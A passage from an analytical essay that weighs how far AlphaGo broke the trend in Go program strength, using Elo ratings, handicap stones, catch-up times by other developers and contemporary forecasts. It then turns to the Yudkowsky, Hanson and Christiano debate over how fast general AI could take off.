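The contrast with chess is real, but the two records are measured differently. The Swedish association tests programs on standard hardware, so its list leaves out machines such as Deep Blue, the special-purpose IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A Go list with the same rules would have left out the cluster that ran AlphaGo Fan, but might have included the single-machine version, which was 961 points above Crazy Stone, or 4.8 years ahead at 200 points a year.

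The chess data also end in 2018, before most leading chess programs had adopted neural networks. Christiano, writing three years later, thought the latest entry on the Swedish list was the first to include them and that their full effect would appear only after further refinement. The smooth chess record therefore mostly shows one kind of program improving, whereas Go programs changed method twice within ten years.

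Christiano attributed the difference to the very small number of people who had been working on Go. Small groups leave more improvements undiscovered, so a large new team can find several at once. Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs but only 49% in Go. The lower figure could mean that method and effort mattered more in Go, which would fit Christiano's explanation, but a noisier record of program strength would also lower it.

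AlexNet, another early success of neural networks, was not a large jump either. It won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin, but AI Impacts estimated that it was less than ten years ahead of trend. AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results from that contest, so the trend there is even less certain than in Go.

### How quickly others caught up

Other programmers needed one to two years to match AlphaGo. This gives a second measure of its lead that does not depend on an extrapolated trend.

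| Date | Program | Developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | DeepZenGo | Zen's programmers, with the company Dwango | lost 1–2 to Cho Chikun, a 9 dan professional, in even games |
| March 2017 | DeepZenGo | as above | beat Iyama Yuta, Japan's top player, but lost to Park Junghwan and Mi Yuting |
| March 2017 | FineArt | Tencent | won the UEC Cup for programs, ahead of DeepZenGo |
| January 2018 | FineArt | Tencent | beat Ke Jie after giving him two stones |
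| May 2018 | ELF OpenGo | Facebook | announced with a 14–0 record against leading professionals, later 20–0 |
| February 2019 | KataGo | David Wu | overtook ELF OpenGo with a small fraction of the training hardware |

DeepZenGo won one game against Cho 13 months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Cho was 60 but had been one of the best players in history, so DeepZenGo was probably at least as strong as Fan. Other programs took longer to match AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. DeepZenGo's results were mixed in March 2017. In January 2018, less than two years after the Lee Sedol match, FineArt gave the world's top player a two-stone handicap and won, so it had very probably passed AlphaGo Lee's level by then.

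AlphaGo Zero's method spread even faster. Within days of the October 2017 paper, Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, a free program that followed the published design. Volunteers ran its training games on their own computers. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale writes in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that superhuman open-source programs became widely available in 2017. This is slightly early, since Leela Zero began with random moves that autumn and needed months of training. Leela Zero's code was open, so players could build tools such as Lizzie, which Karlsson describes as showing the program's reasoning when it picks moves.

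ELF OpenGo came from a Facebook team led by Yuandong Tian, who had earlier written Darkforest. Facebook announced it about seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. It won nearly all its games against that spring's version of Leela Zero. Tian's team considered it roughly comparable to the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained for three days. The team did not claim that it matched the version trained for 40 days, which was rated 5185.

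Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on about 2,000 GPUs for roughly two weeks. Wu's KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo's final version after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. So by early 2019, one programmer with moderate resources could build a stronger program than Facebook had built with a very large cluster. *‘AlphaGo’ directory*, a bibliography on gwern.net, lists the papers on both programs under 2019, about 15 months or more after the AlphaGo Zero paper.

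These lags are much shorter than the five or more years that the ratings imply, mainly because DeepMind published its methods. Other teams could copy the value network from the January 2016 paper instead of inventing it. The lags therefore measure how long it took to reproduce AlphaGo, not how long it would have taken to discover its methods independently. Christiano at one point granted DeepMind a lead of about five years over "the nearest competition". Its practical advantage over rivals who could read its papers was closer to one or two years.

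### One jump or a faster trend?

After October 2015, AlphaGo kept improving much faster than the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, so it was not a single jump. In DeepMind's ratings, it gained 595 points in the next five months and 1,119 in the ten months after that, or about 1,400 a year in both periods. The last step, from Master to Zero, added 327 points in nine months, or about 440 a year.

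Self-play inflated the ratings, but that explains only part of this pace. If Master's true rating was about 4000, AlphaGo still gained around 860 points in the 15 months after the Fan Hui match, or nearly 700 a year, more than three times the old rate.

Programs from other developers also began improving faster. Zen went from 7 dan on KGS in January 2016 to 8 dan in August, a pace of about 390 points a year, after gaining only one rank in the previous four years. Handicap games suggest an even sharper rise. In March 2016 Zen needed three stones to beat Kobayashi Koichi, a 9 dan professional in his sixties. In January 2018 FineArt beat Ke Jie after giving him two stones, a gain of at least five stones in 22 months, or almost three a year. This comparison rests on two games, but both were against people, so self-play cannot have inflated the result.

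The evidence therefore favours a moderate jump followed by a period of faster progress. Under the rule AI Impacts uses, AlphaGo Lee and Master would confirm a new pace rather than count as two further jumps. Land speed records followed a similar pattern, rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year until shortly after the first jet-propelled car, and by 164 a year after that. AI Impacts finds no jumps of ten years or more if it fits one straight line to the whole period, but finds four, of 12 to 25 years, if it divides the record into several lines.

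The faster pace in Go depended partly on spending that could not keep growing so quickly. Training AlphaGo Zero took perhaps 250 times as much computing power as training AlphaGo Fan. KataGo later greatly reduced the computing power needed for training, which gave other programmers some of the same benefit. By then, programs probably had little room left to improve, measured in handicap stones. A common guess is that perfect play is only about three stones above the best professionals. If so, a program that could give Ke Jie two stones had already covered most of that distance.

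## How much of the surprise came from how the result was measured and made public?

After corrections for hardware and inflated ratings, AlphaGo was perhaps two to five years ahead of trend when it beat Fan Hui. Many people reacted as if the lead were ten years or more, and Google DeepMind still describes AlphaGo as having defeated a world champion "a decade before experts thought possible". Some of the difference is a display effect, meaning that the jump in strength looked larger than it was because of the scale, threshold or timing with which people saw the results.

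### Steady ratings, sudden wins

Under the Elo formula, steady improvement produces a rapid change in results when two players are about equal. Suppose a program starts 800 points below a champion and gains 200 points every year, while the champion's rating stays the same. They play a best-of-five match each year. If p is the program's chance of winning one game, its chance of winning the match is p³(10 − 15p + 6p²).

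| Year | Program's rating minus champion's | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 | −600 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 2 | −400 | 9% | 0.7% |
| 3 | −200 | 24% | 9% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | +200 | 76% | 91% |
| 6 | +400 | 91% | 99.3% |

The program improves at the same rate throughout, but its chance of winning the match rises from 9% to 91% between years 3 and 5. Someone who looked only at match results would probably see no progress for several years and then see the program suddenly start winning.

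The versions of AlphaGo that played its two famous matches were rated on either side of this steep stretch. If Lee Sedol's rating was about 3500, as the 4–1 score suggests, the October version was about 360 points below him and had roughly a 1% chance of beating him in a match. The March version was about 240 points above him and had a 94% chance. At the earlier pace of 200 points a year, that 600-point gain would have taken three years. The formula explains why a gain of that size reversed the likely result, but not how DeepMind achieved it in five months.

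The blogger Scott Alexander gives a more extreme example in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the dispute between the two researchers. Imagine that an AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but that people can measure it only vaguely. Going from 5 to 15 in a year leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 in a year transforms society. People later discover a measure on which progress had been steady all along. Go players already had measures of strength, having used Elo ratings and handicap stones for decades.

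### Did someone pick stones in hindsight?

In the 2021 discussion between Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky suspected that someone had looked back at the history of Go programs and tried different measures until one made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like in pawn handicaps, and whether the professional Go ranks were close together in Elo or only in stones.

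Christiano answered that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, equal to the gap that a one-stone handicap offsets between amateurs. He added that the graph of progress he had posted dated from 2014, well before AlphaGo. The Katja Grace report he had linked is from 2013, and the Ing Foundation had set its prizes in handicap stones since the 1980s, so the unit was not chosen in hindsight. Hindsight could more easily have affected the baseline and the yearly rate, and Christiano's own estimate doubled when he reconsidered them.

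The professional ranks are close together in Elo too. Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were seven ranks and about 600 points apart, or about 85 points per rank, compared with about 230 per rank for strong amateurs.

The unit of measurement affects how AlphaGo compares with earlier advances. In *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, on a Go forum, pookpooi counted the progress of programs in stones. Monte Carlo tree search added five stones, from 7 kyu to 2 kyu, and later refinements added six more, up to 5 dan. Deep learning then added four, up to 9 dan, and better learning methods another five. By this count, the first deep-learning jump was smaller than the first Monte Carlo jump. In Elo the two jumps are about the same size, because at the KGS rates the five kyu stones equal about 860 points and the four dan stones about 900.

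Above human level, Elo ratings and handicap stones give very different impressions of a program's strength. *Truth from Zero* (2017) judges AlphaGo Zero by its rating of 5185, more than 1,500 points above the best human player. By the Elo formula, that player would win fewer than one game in 5,000 against it. Yet Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that in 2026 the leading Korean professional Shin Jinseo won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. KataGo is a different program, and self-play probably inflated AlphaGo Zero's rating. Still, a program can beat the best human almost every time without a handicap and be only about two stones stronger.

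Elo better measures who will win, while handicap stones come closer to measuring how much better one player's moves are. Converting between them at a fixed rate hides this difference. One forum member wrote in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* (2018) that the rule of 100 Elo points per rank "breaks down all over the place".

### The narrow professional range

News reports usually describe programs as amateur, professional or world-champion level, but these labels cover very unequal ranges. On Wedd's scale, all professionals except a few of the very best fall between about amateur 6⅓ dan and 9 dan, which is less than three of the 38 steps from 30 kyu to 9 dan. A program that improved by one rank a year from 30 kyu would take decades to reach the weakest professionals, and then less than three years to pass nearly all the others.

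Grace estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017. She did not take AlphaGo's short match against Ke Jie in May 2017 as proof that it was better than him overall, so she based the end date on the October version, which won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should win more than half.

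Brundage got a different impression from DeepMind's hardware tests, in which extra chips alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. He suggested that humans occupy "a fairly small band" of the possible levels of skill. He thought that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, better hardware might have taken the same method from amateur to superhuman level in one leap. He saw a similar pattern in Atari games, where programs were close to human performance only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016 their average score was about six times the human level.

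Go programs took decades to cross the wide range of skill from beginners to champions, but most of the publicity was about the narrow part of it from weak professionals to champions. In October 2015 the best public programs were just below the professional range, and by March 2016 AlphaGo was at the top of it or beyond.

A similar improvement at a lower playing strength would have attracted much less attention. Monte Carlo tree search initially raised programs by about 860 Elo points by pookpooi's count, which is within the plausible range for AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. But it only took them from one amateur level to another, so there was no win over a professional to report.

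But the narrow range can't fully explain why progress seemed so fast. The 600-point gap between Fan and Lee equaled about three years of progress at the earlier rate.

### A secret match and few public games

DeepMind played the Fan Hui match behind closed doors, according to Google Research's *AlphaGo*. The last game was on 9 October 2015, but DeepMind kept the result secret until *Nature* published the paper 110 days later. The match against Lee began 42 days after that. Someone following the news therefore saw AlphaGo gain 595 points in six weeks, a pace of more than 5,000 points a year. The gain actually took five months, a pace of about 1,400 points a year.

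The delay also meant that everyone else was judging an old version of the program. If AlphaGo improved steadily between the two matches, then by the day of the announcement it was already about 430 points stronger than the version in the paper. This helps explain why Lee and other professionals underestimated the version that played in Seoul.

This mistake was easier to make because AlphaGo does not try to win by a large margin. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, wrote during the Seoul match that its games could look evenly balanced to human players although the machine won in the end. He later added that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had partly invalidated the essay. DeepMind's staff had better information, since they could see the program's estimate of its chances. In one game they were confident of winning after about three hours, roughly half an hour before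 Lee resigned, while the expert commentators were still unsure.

Earlier programs had been much easier to follow because Zen and Crazy Stone played many games on KGS, where anyone could look up their ranks. When Huang announced AlphaGo to other programmers, one who signed as Yamato asked whether it would play on KGS too and guessed that it must be 9 dan. But the next games that outsiders saw were the ones against Lee.

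By January 2017 AlphaGo had played only around a dozen public games, according to Scientific American. DeepMind had just tested a new version online under other names, and many observers suspected that a different team had written the program. Coulom expected the results of these fast games to predict results in slower ones well. In May 2017 DeepMind showed a graph comparing the strength of different versions of AlphaGo, and pookpooi shared it with other players in *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*.

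Steady progress looks like a series of jumps when results are published months apart. If AlphaGo had gained 115 rating points every month, its rating would have risen by 575 points between matches five months apart and by 1,150 between matches ten months apart. In DeepMind's ratings, the increases over those intervals were 595 and 1,119 points.

### Was progress smooth inside DeepMind?

These figures suggest that AlphaGo improved fairly smoothly after October 2015, though three versions are too few to rule out sudden gains in between. One reader of Alexander's essay was willing to believe that AlphaGo's Elo rating within DeepMind formed a continuous curve from 2014 to 2018, but considered this a poor argument for gradual progress. The reader argued that someone looking back can always find some measure, group or period that a straight line roughly fits, and that people outside DeepMind still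 saw a sudden change.

That objection is stronger against the choice of group than against the choice of measure. AI Impacts limits its claim that large jumps are rare to "natural and desirable metrics", and Elo ratings for Go easily qualify. But nobody outside DeepMind could have used its unpublished curve to predict when a program would beat Lee Sedol.

Another reader thought DeepMind had combined tree search, neural networks and the use of graphics processors, all public years earlier, into something far stronger than any of them alone. On this view, AlphaGo's progress was neither incremental nor a technical break. That describes much of the program fairly, but it leaves out the value network, which had no known working equivalent in the leading public programs.

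In a Facebook comment quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace explained that by "discontinuity" she usually means one system doing much better than a previous one, not a sudden change while a single system is training. By that definition, public programs could show a discontinuity even if each of DeepMind's internal versions was only slightly better than the last.

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks how many designs DeepMind tried before it found the one that worked, and how good the second-best was. The tests that removed parts of AlphaGo give a partial answer. The best reduced version, which had no value network, was still 487 points above Crazy Stone, so DeepMind plausibly had intermediate programs that were stronger than anything public. But these versions were cut down from the finished program, so they don't show what the team had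 built earlier or in what order.

Even if progress inside DeepMind was smooth, it must have been very fast. Test results suggest that DeepMind's network of December 2014, combined with search, was roughly as strong as Pachi, which was rated about 1,300 in DeepMind's later tournament. If that combination was DeepMind's best program at the time, the company's best rating rose by about 1,800 points in the ten months before the Fan Hui match, or about 2,200 a year.

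This is a rough estimate, because the tests used different conditions and part of the gain came from the large cluster. But even if the estimate were several times too high, the pace would be well above the earlier 200 points a year. So if AlphaGo improved smoothly inside the company, that would mean a short period of extremely fast progress instead of a sudden jump, and it would still be a break from the earlier trend.

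### Where the "decade" came from

The claim that AlphaGo came ten years early rests on what people expected. In the abstract of the *Nature* paper, Huang and colleagues call the defeat of a professional on the full board "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". On the day of the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that they had observed a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go. The abstract does not mention a trend, and DeepMind's ratings imply a lead of about six years.

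At least one source of the expectation was a remark that Coulom made to *Wired* in 2014, cited by Irpan (2016), who had studied Monte Carlo tree search. After Crazy Stone beat Yoda Norimoto with a four-stone handicap, Coulom predicted that machines would need another ten years to beat the best players without a handicap. Irpan notes that Coulom said this before DeepMind's December 2014 paper showed how well a neural network could play without search.

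Coulom's ten-year prediction was about beating players like Lee Sedol, but the AlphaGo paper's abstract applied a ten-year forecast to the defeat of Fan Hui, a much weaker player. AlphaGo beat Lee about eight years earlier than Coulom had predicted.

Brundage knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on the future of Go programs, and he called the claims of a long wait cherry-picked. He reported two forecasts that were more optimistic, from Hiroshi Yamashita, the programmer who published ratings for the program server CGOS, and Michael Bowling, who had led the development of a program that essentially solved a form of poker. The table compares these with Coulom's forecast and one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

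| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Compared with the win over Lee in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita | 2011 | superhuman program in four years | one year too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | win against the best players in ten years | eight years too late |
| Bostrom | 2014 | win against the world champion in about a decade, if the recent pace continued | eight years too late |
| Bowling | 2015 | superhuman program in at most five years | correct |

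Bostrom put the recent pace of improvement at about one dan a year. In 2014, programs still needed a four-stone handicap against a top professional. On the amateur scale, closing that gap at Bostrom's pace would have taken four years, not the ten he forecast. He may have counted each professional rank as a full step. A 6 dan program would then need one year to reach 7 dan and another nine to climb from 1 to 9 dan as a professional.

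Yamashita's forecast fits the same rate without this problem. Zen held 5 dan in June 2011, so at one rank a year it would have reached 9 dan in 2015. But soon after June 2011 programs began to improve more slowly, and Brundage thought Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the calculation in early 2015. The forecast was close partly because DeepMind made up for a slowdown that Yamashita had not foreseen.

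Coulom had good reason to be more pessimistic. In the years after early 2012, programs gained at most about a quarter of a rank a year, and at that pace gaining four stones would have taken 16 years. He overlooked the possibility of a new method and a much larger team. But Alex Champandard said that game AI experts at a gathering about a year before the match with Lee generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

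Even so, experts were surprised. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, said in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) that researchers had been waiting for computers to master the game but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Irpan found the result very impressive but not surprising, because the 2014 paper had shown what the next step should be. However, he wrote this the day after the announcement, when that step was easier to see. Brundage also reported Bowling's forecast only after the Fan Hui result was public, so his examples, like DeepMind's, are not a representative sample.

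### What forecasters recorded at the time

Forecasting websites avoid this problem because they store predictions before the outcome is known. Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, opened the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) on 22 December 2015. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui ten weeks earlier, but the question covered only 2016. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast was 30% before the news and 90% afterwards. A participant in a later online discussion put the earlier figure at about 20%.

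The Metaculus score for the question supports a figure in this range. A constant forecast of 50% earns zero points, and the 131 users together scored −4.4, so their forecasts were slightly worse than that on average. A forecast of 27% until the announcement and 90% from then until the question closed would produce this score.

An increase from 30% to 90% multiplies the odds by 21, so the announcement was major news to these forecasters. But someone could expect a program to beat a professional within three years and still doubt that it would happen in 2016, so the low starting figure doesn't mean they thought a win was at least a decade away. The secrecy also mattered, because a forecaster who had known about the October match would hardly have said 30%.

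The win over Lee surprised forecasters much less. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened on 2 February and attracted 571 forecasters. The day before the first game, they put AlphaGo's chance at 65%, which had been fairly stable for a month, and Metaculus users put it at 64%. Good Judgment Open's final figure of 98% doesn't show foresight, because the question closed on 12 March, after AlphaGo had won at least two games.

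In a best-of-five match, a 65% chance of winning corresponds to a 58% chance in each game, or a lead of about 56 Elo points. Forecasters did not necessarily think the players were that close. They may have been unsure whether AlphaGo had improved a lot or only a little since October, because they had no public games to judge by.

Forecasters changed their minds quickly after AlphaGo won the first two games. Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* ended with a forecast of 25%, which implies a 91% chance of AlphaGo winning each game, or a lead of about 400 rating points. Lee then won the fourth game. If the final score of 4–1 reflects the real difference between them, his chance of winning at least one of those three games was about 49%, so forecasters had probably switched from underrating AlphaGo to slightly overrating it. Metaculus' *Will a human beat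 AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) had a forecast of 1%, and no human beat AlphaGo that year.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he had agreed with them at the time. Another participant replied that forecasts on two websites had put the chance at 65% and 64%. Yudkowsky pointed out that both websites accepted forecasts from anyone, and that he had meant only superforecasters. He linked to a comment by one of them but acknowledged that his memory of having read it might be false.

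On Metaculus, a fairly large group of users gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning, but more than 80% of users gave it a higher chance. Yudkowsky may be right about some superforecasters, although one comment is not enough to show what they believed as a group. The recorded averages do not support the claim that forecasters in general expected Lee to win. Others in the discussion noted that the larger surprise had come in January, with the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

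### What the ratings still show

Secrecy and the narrow range of professional strength can explain much of why Go seemed to go from unsolved to solved within weeks. They don't explain AlphaGo's measured lead over earlier programs. DeepMind tested AlphaGo against the 2015 edition of Crazy Stone and found a gap of 1,211 points. That gap doesn't depend on how strong professionals are, and it would be the same if DeepMind had announced the result in October. The doubts about it concern hardware, the short time limits and the use of games between programs.

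People said AlphaGo came a decade early because they were comparing it with forecasts. Ratings implied that it was about six years early, given how fast programs had been improving, so at least four of the ten years came from using forecasts as the comparison.

Measuring the single-machine version of AlphaGo's lead in handicap stones instead of Elo shortens it by less than a year. It was about four years ahead based on its handicap games, assuming programs improve by one stone a year, and 4.8 years ahead based on its Elo lead over Crazy Stone.

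A trend line can also hide a change in method. The writer Gwern, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, objected to dismissing AlphaGo as a continuation of the trend in earlier tree-search programs. Those programs had stopped improving, and in 2021 programs that relied on tree search alone still could not approach the level of human champions. Even if AlphaGo had fallen exactly on the old trend line, tree search alone would probably not have reached the same strength.

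## What does AlphaGo show about sudden progress in AI?

AlphaGo shows that one company can jump several years ahead in a field where few people had worked. It is a separate question whether a company could do the same with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on their shared blog in 2008, well before AlphaGo. Hanson expected many firms to develop AGI gradually. Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world within a few hours to a few years, which both men call "foom". Paul Christiano later made his own arguments for gradual development.

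### Yudkowsky: a few ideas and one laboratory

Yudkowsky set out his reading of AlphaGo during the Lee Sedol match in March 2016. After AlphaGo Zero appeared, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, added that DeepMind had thrown out centuries of human Go knowledge and ended up with a stronger program. He used the case again on 14 September 2021, when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the pace of AI progress online. His argument has four premises:

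1. AlphaGo contained little new technology, yet it broke the trend in Go.
2. One company did this alone, without help from the people who wrote the other leading Go programs.
3. The program spent very little time at the level of the best human players.
4. AGI will be like Go in these ways.

Little in AlphaGo was new. The main addition was the value network, which raised the single-machine version's rating by 474 points. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, compared AlphaGo with programs for Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The Arimaa program that beat the top human players had gained about 400 Elo points over the previous year, but from many separate changes, the largest worth only about 80 points each. By that standard, AlphaGo's progress came in unusually large steps.

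Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that an AI with 95% of another's technology may have less than a tenth of its effect on the world. He is right about achievements that require crossing a threshold, such as beating a professional, but Go strength itself rose in stages as DeepMind added parts. Without its value network, AlphaGo on one machine was still 487 Elo points above Crazy Stone, about half of the complete program's lead. But the Elo formula gives that version only a 6% chance of winning a game against Fan Hui, and about one chance in 600 of winning a five-game match.

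A single laboratory did get ahead, but its lead was short. Volunteers began copying AlphaGo Zero within days, and Facebook roughly matched the smaller version of it in about seven months. Yudkowsky suggested in 2017 that if nobody else could build the program, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise. He also noted that DeepMind had published the method for the October 2015 version, since the fate of the world did not depend on Go. A company that kept its methods secret would probably have stayed ahead for longer, but the Go case can't show how much longer.

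Yudkowsky also wrote that AI had been about as good as the best human players for just one week, in late January 2016, but this estimate was too short. If AlphaGo improved steadily between its two matches, it gained about 120 points a month. It would then have been within 100 points of Lee's estimated rating of 3500 for about seven weeks, from mid-December to early February. That is still very short compared with the decades programs had spent below that level.

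After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added that programs might remain partly superhuman but beatable for longer than he had thought. The attacks on KataGo, more than six years after Lee's win, support his revised view.

Yudkowsky's original argument that an AI could suddenly take the lead relied on the AI redesigning itself, with each improvement making the next one easier. But people redesigned AlphaGo Zero, and he took the speed of the result as a sign that very fast gains don't even require self-improvement. This is a fair inference, although some of that speed came from DeepMind using perhaps 250 times as much computing power for training. He admits that he would not have predicted AlphaGo either, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast for his side.

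### Hanson: a lead in one task

Hanson replied to the fourth premise on Overcoming Bias. He accepted that a small team working in secret can sometimes improve a single product greatly. But he argued that a nation's output combines the work of many teams, so no single innovation changes the total much, and nations grow more steadily than firms.

Hanson thinks AGI would be more like a nation than a product, because it would have to be good at almost everything that matters to an economy. He compares a Go program to an ordinary product, so a sudden gain in Go would not be unusual for software, and it would not suggest that one team could build AGI far ahead of everyone else.

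He did not rule that out. He asked that people who expected it collect data on many software projects and show that some type of AI software combines large jumps with wide scope. AlphaGo is a single case, so it cannot meet that request, however large its jump was.

When Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2017, Hanson described AlphaGo Zero as another simple, general tool. Computer science already had several that did their jobs better than people, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting straight lines to data. He thought a system with broad abilities would need complicated combinations of many tools, so finding one more would not give a team much of an advantage. Yudkowsky considered it very suggestive that parts which looked general had produced such a strong result in a narrow task. Hanson answered that the parts were general compared with Go, but not compared with the range of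 things people can do.

### Did AlphaZero weaken Hanson's reply?

Readers of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay disagreed about whether AlphaGo Zero's method would work in chess. One expected it to work with hardly any changes. Another doubted this because the chessboard is small, counting pieces already gives a useful score with little computation, and a slow neural network would leave less time for search. Less than two months later, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, after at most a day of training.

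This weakens Hanson's reply a little, because one learning method had mastered three games with no human examples and so was clearly not specific to Go. But AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game. The three games also share features that suit the method and that most paid work lacks: both players can see the whole position, the rules never change, the winner is clear, and a computer can play millions of practice games at little risk.

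Language models were a more serious problem for Hanson's view. In the 2017 discussion, a reader who mostly agreed with Hanson named two findings that would change the reader's own mind. One was a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex, which Hanson thought was a reasonable test. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo commented on Yudkowsky's essay that GPT-2 and GPT-3 seemed to fit much of its description of AlphaGo Zero. These OpenAI language models used a standard network design and a great deal of computing power, yet they could do many tasks without special training for each. Models of this type now write software, translate and prove theorems, which is strong evidence against the idea that broad abilities require many specialised parts.

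Hanson's other claim, that no team would get very far ahead, has held up better. With a year's hindsight, Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of everyone else, which is about as long as other programmers took to catch up with AlphaGo. In both cases, a simple, general method gave its first developer a real but temporary lead.

### Christiano: few people had tried

In a second discussion with colleagues, on 20 and 21 September 2021, Christiano gave an explanation for the jump that does not depend on Go being a narrow task. He argued that people had invested extremely little in Go programs, which left many improvements for a large team to find. On his account, AI that earns a lot of money will attract many more people, who will use each improvement as soon as they can. Progress should then be fairly smooth, and no company should get years ahead of the rest.

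Christiano accepted Yudkowsky's description of their disagreement as "innovation" versus "industry". He said that inventions can appear suddenly but usually start small, and that they have become industries by the time they matter a great deal. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to improve a lot before it was important. He considered the atomic bomb about as sudden as an important technology could be, and even that took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

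Yudkowsky answered that he expected AGI to be different from earlier technologies, which is why he worried about it so much more. Christiano conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI grew the way AlphaZero's skill had, the change would be extremely fast. He gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

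### Does low investment explain the jump or excuse it?

Christiano had not published a forecast from this theory before AlphaGo. *Takeoff Speeds*, the essay that set out his general view, dates from 2018. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky that he would measure progress in Go by how fast ratings rose with time or with research spending, and that he expected the result to look "completely fine". He added that he did not know the history in much detail, and that he should not get too much credit for this prediction because he already knew roughly how things had turned out.

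Extending the earlier trend in Go programs' strength over time would have predicted AlphaGo Fan about six years too late and AlphaGo Zero about fourteen years too late, before any corrections. The results may fit a trend based on spending much better, but nobody has published the figures needed to check.

Counting staff instead of money gives a rough estimate of how much of the jump came from extra effort. Suppose ten people worked on the leading public programs at any one time and together gained 200 points a year. They would have needed about 60 person-years to gain the 1,211 points between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Fan. If 15 to 20 people at DeepMind worked for two years, they put in 30 to 40 person-years. Effort alone would then account for half to two thirds of the jump. The number of outside programmers and the length of DeepMind's project are guesses, and doubling a team rarely doubles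 its output, so this shows only that Christiano's explanation is plausible.

AlphaZero allows a better test, because DeepMind used nearly the same method in games that had received very different amounts of attention from programmers. Chess programmers had worked intensively for decades. In DeepMind's first published match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72, a lead of about 100 Elo points. At the average pace that Thompson and colleagues found for chess programs, that is less than three years of progress. Against Elmo, a leading shogi program, AlphaZero scored 91%, a lead of about 400 points. In Go, the closely related AlphaGo Zero was more than 3,000 points above Crazy Stone.

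Christiano's theory would predict this pattern, but there are other reasons for the small lead in chess. Strong chess programs make few losing mistakes, so even a much better program will draw most of its games against them. Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind was trying to make AlphaZero more general, not to build the strongest possible chess program. A commenter on his essay calculated that AlphaZero's chips had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish's computer. If each doubling of power added 20 points, which is a guess, that difference would give Stockfish about 240 more points, which is more than AlphaZero's lead. But the commenter called these assumptions simplistic, and most leading chess programs have since adopted neural networks, which suggests that the method helped in chess too.

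Low investment therefore probably explains part of the jump in Go. But this explanation can easily become an excuse if people decide that a field was neglected only after someone makes a breakthrough in it. One critic of Christiano's view pointed out that whether a field was neglected depends on how one defines it. Few people were building aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many more were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Similarly, few people worked on Go programs in 2014, but large companies were already spending heavily on neural networks.

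Someone replied in the same discussion that jumps in small fields average out across a large one, so Christiano's theory requires only the large field to progress smoothly. That argument works if no small field matters enough to affect the whole. Yudkowsky's concern is that AGI could come from a small field that does. Another participant imagined companies competing to build immediately useful AI while neglecting a deeper kind of intelligence that has little value until it is complete. In that case, a jump like AlphaGo's could happen within a crowded industry.

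Yudkowsky's example of AlphaFold 2 is harder for Christiano to explain. This DeepMind program predicts the shapes of proteins, and it performed far better than specialists had expected. Many academic groups had worked on the problem for decades, so it was not neglected the way Go was. Christiano could reply that no company had previously put a comparable engineering team on it, but by that standard most scientific problems would count as neglected, and his theory would allow many more jumps.

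Forecasts recorded in advance are a better test of Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views than either man's interpretation of Go's history. The two eventually found that they disagreed about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky thought it somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. This is only slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because the two forecasts were close together.

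### How rare are sudden jumps?

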